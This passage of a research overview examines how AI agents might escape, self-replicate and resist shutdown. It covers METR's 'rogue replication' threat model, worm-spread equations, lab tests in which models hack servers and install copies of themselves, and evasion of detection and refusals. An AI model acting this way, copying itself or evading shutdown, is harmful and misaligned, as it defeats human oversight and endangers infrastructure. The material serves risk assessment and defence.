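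Defenders can also exploit flaws that a rogue AI's copies share. If the copies all hide in the same way, someone who finds one knows how to look for the others. Copies that changed as they spread would be harder to catch, but they would gradually lose whatever similarities had let them work together.

### Viruses that need no superintelligence

Turchin and Denkenberger reject the idea that AI catastrophe begins at one level of intelligence. They sort possible catastrophes by how capable the AI is and by who or what is responsible, such as careless people, terrorists or the AI itself. Different catastrophes dominate at each level, and several come before AI can improve itself. The ones that involve hacking or infrastructure are:

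- an accident, in which human error with a narrow AI damages critical infrastructure;
- a virus with some AI abilities that attacks infrastructure around the world, perhaps because a weapon meant for one country has spread;
- ransomware that keeps the money it extorts and pays people to install it on more computers and add new features;
- a "multipandemic", in which many AI viruses appear at almost the same time.

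The ransomware is a particularly good example of ordinary competence because it isn't clever enough to improve itself, but can become more capable by hiring people to improve it. Human-level AI that couldn't improve itself would pose many of the same risks as these narrower systems. Turchin and Denkenberger think it might even gain a decisive advantage over humanity, but the advantage would be much smaller than a superintelligence's, and the AI might need to fight a physical war to use it.

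Turchin and Denkenberger admit that a virus confined to one area, such as home electronics or transport, wouldn't cause extinction. A global catastrophe would require either many viruses at once or one that could reach almost every computer, and someone would have to design the attack to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could turn off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would be much worse. They leave the probabilities to future research, so their classification shows the variety of possible disasters but not how much to worry about each.

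They argue that a virus could do lasting harm because power stations, transport and food production are losing the ability to run without computers. Once that ability is gone, turning off the computers would leave people without food, heating and medicine. How close societies are to that point is an empirical question, and an outage that engineers fix the same day is little evidence of what would happen in one that lasted all winter.

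Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar leap. They argue that AI could find more weaknesses, run millions of systems in parallel and let less skilled people carry out attacks that damage physical equipment. Their example is a Russian military unit's 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. They then say that AI-enhanced attacks could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on infrastructure, but they don't explain how AI would make attacks so much worse than an outage of several hours in part of one country. They also admit that nobody knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

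A smaller attack might still cause a catastrophe by starting a war. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, attacks that destroy infrastructure are rare partly because they count as acts of war and invite a military response. If AI helped attackers hide, they would have less to fear, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. The AI would only need to be good enough to cause some damage and conceal who was responsible, because human armies would cause the rest of the damage.

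The most dramatic hacking scenarios require more of the AI. In one scenario, a government releases an AI to attack a single company, and the AI copies itself onto other computers as it works. Some copies lose the restriction that limited them to that target. These spread more widely than the others and soon make up most of the population. They infect a large share of the world's computers, and any new ones people install, so humanity permanently loses the use of digital technology.

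The scenario doesn't require malice, but the copies would have to find new flaws faster than the whole world can fix them, indefinitely, which sounds more like the work of a superhuman hacker than a competent one. An ordinary computer is also too small for a large model, so each copy would have to run across many machines and pass data between them over slow connections. This might waste 99.9% of their computing power and leave the AI taking a second or more to produce each token. Specialised data centres would suit it much better, but there are fewer of them and they have better security. People could also rebuild some computers without connecting them to the internet. The scenario is a reason to fear a long and very expensive fight with a virus, but permanent defeat seems much less likely.

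### Ordinary weapons and human planners

In 2010, investigators discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site while showing the technicians false readings. The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes the worm as a model for how AI might defeat humanity. It argues that drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and ordinary robots would be enough. This is a reply to sceptics, who often say that AI can't hurt anyone because computers have no arms or legs. Some people answer them instead with almost magical technology, such as nanotechnology. The Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs had a few large advantages, but everything they did was normal warfare.

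The essay assumes a "vastly superhuman adversary" that secretly controls all the leading AI companies and persuades people to automate the economy before it attacks. So although the adversary's weapons are ordinary, the essay isn't an argument that ordinary intelligence would be enough. A commenter objected that if people kept control of dangerous equipment, such as drones and laboratories that can make viruses, the story could never reach mass killing. The commenter also thought that AI would have to be well above human level to be dangerous just by existing. That may be right about AI acting alone, but people don't always keep control of dangerous equipment, and some of them would use it.

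People could supply the strategy as well. Stuxnet's makers chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning, and the worm only carried out the attack. A capable AI with no goals of its own could do far more for whoever directed it, and it could work for many groups at once. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone connected it to tools, named it ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues recount that it collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. It failed because it couldn't plan, hack or survive by itself, but it didn't need its own goal because a person had supplied one.

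If people direct the AI agents, catastrophe doesn't require a rogue AI or millions of copies that share a goal. But one person can direct only so many agents, and groups have to recruit, communicate and pay for things, which police can detect. Many attackers want money or territory, so they have reasons to stop short of destroying everything. The danger comes from the few without such reasons, and from states that miscalculate. AI that is only as good as a human hacker would mostly give attackers more hackers at lower cost. States could already hire hackers, so groups that couldn't would gain the most.

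Bales offers the most developed argument that catastrophe could come from a world still run by people. He assumes that no single country, company or AI dominates, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. In this scenario, AI still helps people carry out cyberattacks, spreads disinformation, makes weapons easier to build, puts people out of work and concentrates wealth. Bales argues that the combined effect could be much worse than the sum of these harms, because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Governments facing constant cyberattacks have less time and money for everything else, much as Britain's health system had little spare capacity at the worst moments of the Covid pandemic. A long series of disasters can also wear people out, and disinformation makes it harder for them to agree on what to do.

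People might recover easily from an attack on infrastructure in a good year but much more slowly during a pandemic or a political crisis, which is a reason to be careful about assuming they would recover. A weakened society would also be easier to take over, so an AI might succeed with less ability than it would otherwise need.

Bales says he aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it's likely. He sets aside the chance that AI will help defenders more than attackers, and he doesn't estimate how strongly the harms would interact. His existential outcomes also go well beyond hacking. In one, a small elite holds nearly all the power for a very long time, and in another, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. Cyberattacks could make either outcome more likely by exhausting the institutions that might have prevented it, but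 they wouldn't be enough to cause it.

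## How a population of self-copying AI agents is supposed to grow and survive

The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation run on the computers of the company that trained them. Copies outside the company would need to get their own computers and keep people from taking them back. METR, the non-profit that first proposed testing for autonomous replication, calls this threat "rogue replication". METR defines it as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to prevent anyone from shutting them down. It considers this one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. If AI systems can do neither, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it allows that there may be other routes.

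For rogue replication to end in catastrophe, a model has to get loose, obtain computing power, multiply, avoid shutdown and then do enormous harm. Some of these stages are much easier than others, and people could help with any of them.

### Getting loose

The simplest way for a model to start spreading is for someone to release it on purpose. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative face barriers that people deploying self-replicating agents do not. A person can supply an open-weight model, a first server and some money. An agent acting alone inside an AI company would have to get its weights, a huge and guarded file, out of the company's network before anyone noticed.

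A population of self-copying agents could also start by accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that someone deploys for an ordinary task, and whose copies keep running without permission after the task ends. It suggests that organisations limit how many copies an agent can make and how much money it can spend in total. Those limits would help a careless company but wouldn't stop someone who wants the agent to spread.

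By October 2026, AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers and out of environments meant to contain them, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical. The difference matters because an agent that breaks out of a test while its model is still running on the developer's servers will stop when the developer turns those servers off.

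### Finding computers

An escaped agent could rent computers or steal them. Renting works only if each copy earns more than it costs. Suppose a server costs $1 an hour. If a copy earns 90 cents an hour from freelance work or fraud, it stops running when its savings run out. If it earns $1.10, ten copies can pay for an eleventh, and the population grows. A small increase in earnings could therefore turn certain failure into exponential growth. The growth would slow as more copies competed for the same jobs and victims. Investigators can also trace the account and payment behind every rented server.

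AI agents could run on stolen computers without paying for them, but the hardware that runs leading models is hard to steal. It is so valuable that its owners tend to notice unauthorized use, and they can wipe it and start again. Smaller models can run on many home computers, which people guard much less carefully, but these models are less capable. A rogue population would therefore consist of either a few highly capable copies or many less capable ones.

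In October 2026, Anthropic published research on how rogue AI models might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that work together. *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic said such models might assemble enough computing power from cheap internet-connected devices, and later find ways into data centres. It expects that even small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

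Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He's right that this is a long way from keeping a million copies running. But Anthropic's forecast depends on small models improving at the steps where they now fail, not on the TVs being powerful, and small models have been improving quickly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that nobody yet knows how likely this scenario is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

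### The arithmetic of spreading

Researchers have long described computer worms with equations borrowed from the study of disease. The standard one is:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

- I is the number of infected machines, and dI/dt is how fast that number is changing.
- N is the number of exposed machines, meaning those that the worm could infect.
- b is the spread rate, the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per day when nearly all the others are still clean.
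- c is the clean-up rate, the fraction of infected machines that defenders clean each day.

The first part of the equation counts new infections. As I approaches N, the worm more often reaches machines it has already infected, so the term in brackets shrinks towards zero. The second part subtracts the machines that defenders clean. Cleaned machines can be infected again, as people can catch flu again. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) describes this as the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) and says it applies equally well to computer viruses.

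While I is small compared with N, the population grows exponentially at a rate of b − c, and its doubling time is 0.693 ÷ (b − c), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose a rogue agent's population doubles every three days when nobody cleans anything up (c = 0). Then b is 0.693 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 per day. One copy becomes just over a million after twenty doublings, which take about 60 days.

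Now suppose defenders start cleaning machines. On average a machine stays infected for 1/c days. Growth stops when c equals b, which happens when the average infection lasts 1 ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3 days. If defenders are slower than that, the population grows until it reaches N(1 − c/b) and then stays there. This table shows what happens at different speeds, assuming that N is far more than a million:

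| Average time before defenders clean a machine | Doubling time | Time from one copy to a million | Share of exposed machines infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 days | 60 days | 100% |
| 30 days | 3.5 days | 70 days | 86% |
| 10 days | 5.3 days | 105 days | 57% |
| 5 days | 22 days | 445 days | 13% |
| 4.3 days | No growth | Never | 0% |
| 3 days | Halves every 7 days | Never | 0% |

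If defenders cut their average response time from 30 days to 10, they delay the point at which there are a million copies by only five weeks. Cutting it from 10 days to 5 delays that point by almost another year, and a further cut of less than a day makes the outbreak die out. So defenders can improve a great deal and see little benefit until they get close to the threshold at which the outbreak dies out.

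To stop the population from growing, defenders must clean each machine within about 1.44 times the population's doubling time without clean-up. If the copies doubled every day, defenders would have about a day and a half. In January 2003, the worm Slammer infected 75,000 machines in less than half an hour, and its population at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*. Defenders would have had to clean each machine in about 12 seconds, which nobody could do by hand. Slammer had no intelligence, and it spread so well because a very large number of machines had the same flaw.

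An AI agent that carries its own model couldn't spread as fast as the Slammer worm did. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights is a 60-gigabyte file, which takes 80 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The agent also has to break into the next machine and get the model running there. But a slower worm isn't necessarily easier to stop, because an agent that can try different ways into each machine might be able to infect many more machines than Slammer could.

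A more capable agent might raise b in the equation by breaking in faster, lower c by hiding for longer, or raise N by finding flaws in more kinds of machine. Defenders can push the same three numbers the other way without being cleverer than the agent, by making it harder for infected machines to reach new ones, noticing infections sooner, or fixing the flaw everywhere. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016), which uses the equation without the clean-up term, shows that the time a worm needs to infect a given share of machines is inversely proportional to how fast it scans for them, so halving the scanning rate gives defenders twice as long to respond.

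### Where the equation can mislead

The example assumes that defenders clean machines but leave the flaw that let the agent in. If they also fix the flaw, the machine is no longer exposed, and N falls. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* models permanent removal through patching or disconnection. It notes that automatic systems for detecting and isolating infected machines can work about as fast as the infection. An ordinary worm with one way in would eventually run out of machines, but an agent that could find new flaws would keep putting machines back into N, so defenders could fall behind even while fixing flaws quickly.

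The equation also treats every machine as equally likely to infect every other, but real networks have hubs, machines connected to a huge number of others. A hub that catches the worm again soon after each cleaning can keep a slow outbreak going. *Networking* (2011) recounts work by the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, who found that some networks with very large hubs have no threshold below which an outbreak dies out. This may be why old computer viruses stayed around at low levels for so long despite antivirus software. In such a network, cleaning machines in four days might keep the population small without eliminating it. However, defenders who know where the hubs are can protect them first.

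The equation describes smooth growth, but when there are only a few copies, defenders may happen to find them all before they spread. In the simplest random version of the model, the probability that a single copy's descendants all die out early is c/b, or about 43% if defenders take 10 days on average to find a copy. If someone starts ten copies in ten unrelated places, the probability that all ten lines die out falls to about 0.02%. This is another reason to worry more about deliberate release than about a lone agent that escapes.

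*AgentWorm* (2026) uses the SIS equation to model an attack spreading among 40,000 AI agents that people have already installed. It assumes that in each cycle, every infected agent contacts five others, and people or automatic tools clean 5% of the infected agents. Using success rates from its experiments, it estimates that infection would outpace clean-up by a factor of 21 to 32, and that about 95% to 97% of the agents would end up infected. To stop the growth, defenders would have to clean between two-thirds and four-fifths of the infected agents in every cycle. These are projections from small tests. The equation also keeps the clean-up rate fixed, but real owners would probably clean more than 5% per cycle once they saw nearly every agent misbehaving.

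### Avoiding shutdown

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that once an agent has left the computers it started on and begun to replicate, there is no single off switch. People would face a growing number of agents in many places, with no owner to contact. The same is true of ordinary botnets, which have been very hard to shut down. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a malicious program that had spread around the world, and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

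AI agents of about human ability might be at least as persistent as hacker gangs and insurgents, which have survived for years by splitting into separate groups, so that finding one doesn't lead investigators to the rest. A population of agents could do the same, and it would only need to survive in one place. A single country that didn't cooperate, or a few criminals who sold computing power and asked no questions, might be enough to keep some copies running.

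Staying alive is much easier than becoming large, though. A few hundred copies could look like any small customer of a cloud company, but a million would have to earn or steal enough to attract the attention of banks, police and the owners of the machines. In the equation, b and c are connected because copies that spread faster usually leave more evidence and so get caught faster. Governments could also make computing power harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that rent it out to check who their customers are. Even if some rogue copies survived, this could keep the population's share of the world's computing power small, especially if new chips are controlled more tightly than old ones.

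Evolution might help the copies survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if copies differ from one another, the ones that hide better or make more money will replace the others, without any copy having to plan it. Evolution favours whatever helps copies persist, which could as easily be staying hidden as attacking power grids. Many lineages also die out. Identical copies of a fixed model wouldn't evolve, and retraining a model takes computing power and skill that a population running on hacked office computers might lack.

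### Copying a personality instead of a model

In early 2026, a kind of open-source agent with no built-in model became extremely popular. It ran on its owner's computer and used a commercial model over the internet for its reasoning. The connecting program was the same for everyone. Each person's agent differed in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that contained its instructions, its character and some of its memories.

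This led to the idea of "personality self-replicators". Such an agent would copy only the text files to another server, run the free connecting program there, and rent or borrow a model as before. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much data as the text files. An agent that couldn't steal its own weights could send the text files in about a second. It would still have to pay for the server and the model, find free ones, or use someone else's account.

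These agents could also evolve more easily than agents that carry a model, because changing a line of text is enough to create a mutation. An agent can make useful changes on purpose by thinking about which instructions would help the next copy survive. However, the model it rents still limits how clever it can get.

The model's provider is in a strong position to stop these agents. The model runs on the provider's machines, so when the provider closes an account, every copy that uses the account stops at once. The provider can also train the model to refuse. In the equation, defenders clean machines one at a time, but a provider that learned to recognise a whole family of agents could remove thousands of them in an afternoon. If only a few companies offer models good enough for long, complicated tasks, only those companies have to act.

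Model providers can cut off rogue agents only if they recognise them. Providers process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and a rogue agent's requests can look much like those of a legitimate automated business. An agent that loses one account might get another or move to a different provider. Agents are hardest to stop if they switch to an open-weight model, which no model provider can cut off. The companies that host the servers and handle the payments could still intervene, but there are many more of them. Model providers' power to stop these agents will therefore shrink as open-weight models get better at long tasks.

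Personality self-replicators would probably cause the same problems as computer viruses, such as scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. These would be a costly nuisance and possibly a disaster, but far short of a catastrophe. Personality self-replicators matter here mainly because they could appear before models can copy themselves. Some people hope that clumsy early replicators would alarm the public and give defenders practice, while others fear that people would get used to them, as they have to spam.

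### How close METR thinks it is

METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites METR for an estimate that rogue replication would require a time horizon of weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

In late 2025, METR tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. It then made a deliberately aggressive forecast of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which assumed the fastest plausible rate of improvement and that OpenAI might already have equally good models in private. METR concluded that rogue replication looked very unlikely in the next six months unless there was a sharp break in the trend.

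METR's reasoning was mostly about reliability. Even under the aggressive forecast, AI would probably fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. One of METR's examples was setting up a model so that it keeps running when hardware fails, which a rogue population would have to do on machines it didn't own. METR also expected AI to do worse in the real world than in tests. It had seen agents complete hour-long programming tasks but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A rogue agent would have a harder task, since police and fraud investigators would be trying to catch it.

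A few months later, the limit on how long a task agents could complete had become less reassuring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could now complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Those weaknesses matter more for a rogue agent than for one writing software, because people would be trying to outwit the rogue agent.

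METR's main study of the period, the *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), looked at how agents might run out of control in a different place, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Agents there had good hardware close by, but also security staff watching. METR found that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The study wasn't a fully independent inspection, because the companies could redact information and could have left without anyone being told. But METR had access to their most capable internal models, and the companies had no right to approve the published report.

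These findings don't transfer directly to agents loose on the internet, because an AI company can search all its own machines, while nobody can search every machine in the world. But an agent inside the company starts with computing power and access that an escaped agent would have to find for itself. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026).

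### From a surviving population to a dangerous one

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario written as an independent variation on AI 2027, gives the most detailed picture of what a large rogue population might do. In it, someone releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. Its author expected the population to stop growing at a few million at most, because the models would be too large for the computers available.

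A million copies working at human speed around the clock would put in as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks. In the scenario's November 2026, 70% of the rogue AIs are trying to make money, 20% are fighting cyberwars for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% want to cause destruction. The destructive ones number about 3,000, and each is roughly as good at hacking as a human professional. They attack power grids, water treatment plants and ports, but most of the attacks fail, and poorer countries suffer most. The percentages are the author's guesses, though it makes sense that copies with an income would outnumber copies that only break things, since income pays for more copies.

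Even the botnet Amodei warns about, which might cause billions of dollars in damage, would be a costly disaster in this report's terms. He thinks the damage could be much greater if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

Sceptics say that a rogue population would be unlikely to become powerful. It would operate at the edges of society, evading people's attempts to remove it, and would have to keep improving as fast as the leading AI companies while using a tiny fraction of their computing power. Meanwhile, people are giving millions of other AI systems access to important work, and any that misbehaved would already be inside important institutions. These sceptics think autonomous replication is worth testing for, because models that can do it can probably do other dangerous things, but they don't consider it a major threat in itself.

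This is a good argument against a takeover by rogue AIs of about human ability. It is less convincing about damage to infrastructure, because an agent doesn't have to keep up with the best AI to break into a water company that hasn't updated its software in years.

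## Laboratory tests of whether models can hack and copy themselves

METR's forecasts and the growth equation both depend on how often an AI agent can break into a computer and get a working copy running there. Researchers have been measuring this in laboratories since 2023, with much more demanding tests over time. The early tests covered separate skills. The next ones required a model to copy itself to a computer it could already use. Later tests required it to break into the computer first, and the latest required it to spread through a whole network. The researchers told the models to do these things, so the results measure capability and don't show what models would do unprompted.

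### Separate skills

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues released in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights off its owner's systems, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copies running. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the model had ten attempts at each task and passed if any of them worked, so an agent that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of passing.

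Whether ten attempts are too many depends on the task. An agent can retry a failed installation all night, perhaps without anyone noticing. But if it fails to get into a bank account, the bank may freeze the account.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. An agent that succeeds at each separate skill 60% of the time would still usually fail at the whole process. If replication took four independent steps, the agent would complete all four about 13% of the time. At 5% per step, it would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. Replication can therefore go quite suddenly from practically impossible to feasible but unreliable, which is a reason not to be too reassured when a model fails most of the steps.

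However, Black and colleagues never asked a model to do all the steps in a row. A model that is good at each step might still lose track of the task halfway through.

### Copying to a computer the model can already use

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI could replicate itself, a line many companies and governments had said it shouldn't cross. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes how they told two open-weight models to replicate themselves and then didn't intervene. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in nine.

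The group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models ten times each, and 11 succeeded. To succeed, a model had to copy its weights and connecting program to a second machine, install any missing software there, and start a copy that responded to new instructions. The copy also had to keep working if someone switched off the original, so the researchers mostly used open-weight models, which don't depend on a developer's servers.

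Larger models did better, with success rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Every model that succeeded scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general AI ability. Models seem to gain the ability to replicate as they get better at reasoning and following instructions, without needing to be trained for it.

Each model had only ten trials, so the measured success rates are imprecise. A model that succeeded seven times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten trials about 60% of the time, so some of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been able to succeed occasionally.

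OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their models, which were more capable than the ones in the Fudan study, could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. The Fudan researchers think the way a test connects a model to its tools can greatly affect the results. The program they used to make this connection had the model plan three steps ahead and list what it was still missing. The company tests also covered different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other as directly as the headlines suggested.

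Critics of the first study thought the task was too easy for success to count as crossing a red line. The model already had a working installation to copy, and the job took roughly 30 steps of writing code and typing commands, which language models are good at. The "second machine" was simulated on the same physical server. Someone could also attach a model's weights to an ordinary computer virus, which would copy them without the model doing anything. The critics are right that copying files isn't dangerous by itself. The danger depends on whether an AI can spread to places that an ordinary virus couldn't.

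In the larger study, the researchers made the second machine harder to use, with missing software, a restricted network connection or too little disk space, and some attempts still succeeded. An ordinary virus would stop if the machine lacked something the virus needed, whereas a model can read the error message and try something else. But the researchers had given the model access to the machine in every trial, and a rogue agent would have to gain that access itself.

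### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published tests in May 2026 that added a break-in. An agent started on one machine and had to find a common kind of security flaw in a website running on another. It then had to use the flaw to take control of that machine, copy a model's weights and connecting program across, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to a request.

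The table shows the results for the first target. Models often refused to take part, so it gives success rates with and without the runs in which they refused.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
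| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The relevant column depends on who is using the model. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, which would slow down an ordinary customer, although refusals were inconsistent. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can retrain it to stop refusing, so for open models the rate without refusals is closer to what a determined attacker would get.

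Palisade had the Claude and GPT models install the largest Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can break into a machine and set up Qwen there. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic. Palisade included these models partly to forecast what open models will be able to do, since it expects them to soon be as good as the best closed ones are now.

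The Qwen models did copy themselves. The one with 27 billion weights did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Its task was a little easier, though, because it had a smaller file to move than GPT-5.4 did. It also handed the copying to a second agent, which started with a fresh memory, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session.

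The share of Claude's runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because newer models were better at transferring and installing the weights. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only eight, and only two of those copies worked. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and usually transferred the weights, but most of its copies wouldn't run. Opus 4.6 could finish the installation. The break-in was so easy that even the oldest Claude model always succeeded, so the results reveal little about how these models would do against a well-defended machine. They do show that installing a large model on an unfamiliar computer was a serious obstacle in 2025 and had mostly stopped being one by early 2026, at least for the best models.

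A population can grow only if the copies can make more copies. Palisade tested this with the largest Qwen model, which succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against a second and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. The researchers started each stage from a successful copy. If the stages are independent, an unassisted run would succeed at all three about 0.1% of the time.

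The researchers also ran a chain with no help between stages, giving the Qwen model with 27 billion weights a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when it covered four machines. The run shows that a model can spread this way, but at this model's 33% success rate against the first target, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.

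But a worm can spread even if most of its attempts fail. Each attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, so at a 33% success rate, a copy with plenty of targets could make a new copy every hour and a half to three hours. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. If suitable targets were common, the copies would multiply far faster than people could remove them.

But suitable targets are rare. A target needs a powerful chip and enough free disk space, which is 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model. It must also be reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agent can exploit. Palisade thinks finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but it skipped this step in its tests by naming the target in the instructions. The test targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored login details somewhere real websites rarely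 would. An attacker would normally need several more steps to get from the website to full control of the machine.

The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about AI getting out of control by itself than about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. The two worries overlap because a criminal could release an agent that copies itself.

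### A worm that works out its own attacks

An ordinary worm has a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The team, led by the University of Toronto, tested it on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. They released it from one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

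On average, the worm found 31.3 security flaws per run, took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. These copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and checked every machine directly.

The worm could also spread to machines without powerful chips. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip, and only five of the 33 machines counted as having one. On the other 28, the worm installed only its connecting program, which sent prompts to a model running elsewhere. An agent that breaks into ten thousand office computers might be able to use all of them, even if none could hold the model. The copies would have to share whatever chips the worm had captured, so adding more office computers would give it more places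 to attack from but no more computing power to run the model.

The main experiment didn't fully test this arrangement. The researchers had only 30 chips for the whole project, so the worm used a model running on a shared pool of chips instead of installing the model on each machine it captured. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say that a worm starting with a single chip might spread more slowly than theirs, because its copies would be waiting for one another.

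Once the worm had control of a machine, it started a working copy 88% of the time. That is far better than most of Palisade's models did, but the rate partly reflects the researchers' programming. Without help, the model kept making mistakes when installing software, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. They also broke the attack into phases, gave the model a memory of what it had already tried, and supplied hacking advice when it seemed relevant. Palisade used general-purpose agent programs without such tuning.

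This makes it harder to say what a model of a given size can do. A small model that fails with an ordinary connecting program may succeed with a very good one, so tests using ordinary programs could underestimate what skilled attackers could do with it. But an agent acting alone would have no team of security researchers to build its tools. The Toronto team has kept the worm's code private, so anyone who wanted a similar worm would have to repeat that work.

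Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method, but then wrote code that didn't work. This is probably the easiest of its weaknesses to fix, because newer models write much better code. The worm made up for its failures by trying again, often from a different copy that took a different approach. If every attempt had the same 44% chance of success, five attempts per machine would capture about 94% of machines. The worm had captured 70% after a week, which suggests that some machines were much harder for it than others.

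The worm could retry failed attacks without risk of detection because the simulated network had no antivirus software or active defences. The researchers had also planted at least one flaw in every machine. In a real company, most machines would lack such an easy way in, and each failed attack would give somebody a chance to notice. But the researchers also gave the worm no way to hide and avoided improvements that would have made it stealthier. Nobody knows how a stealthier worm would have done against active defences.

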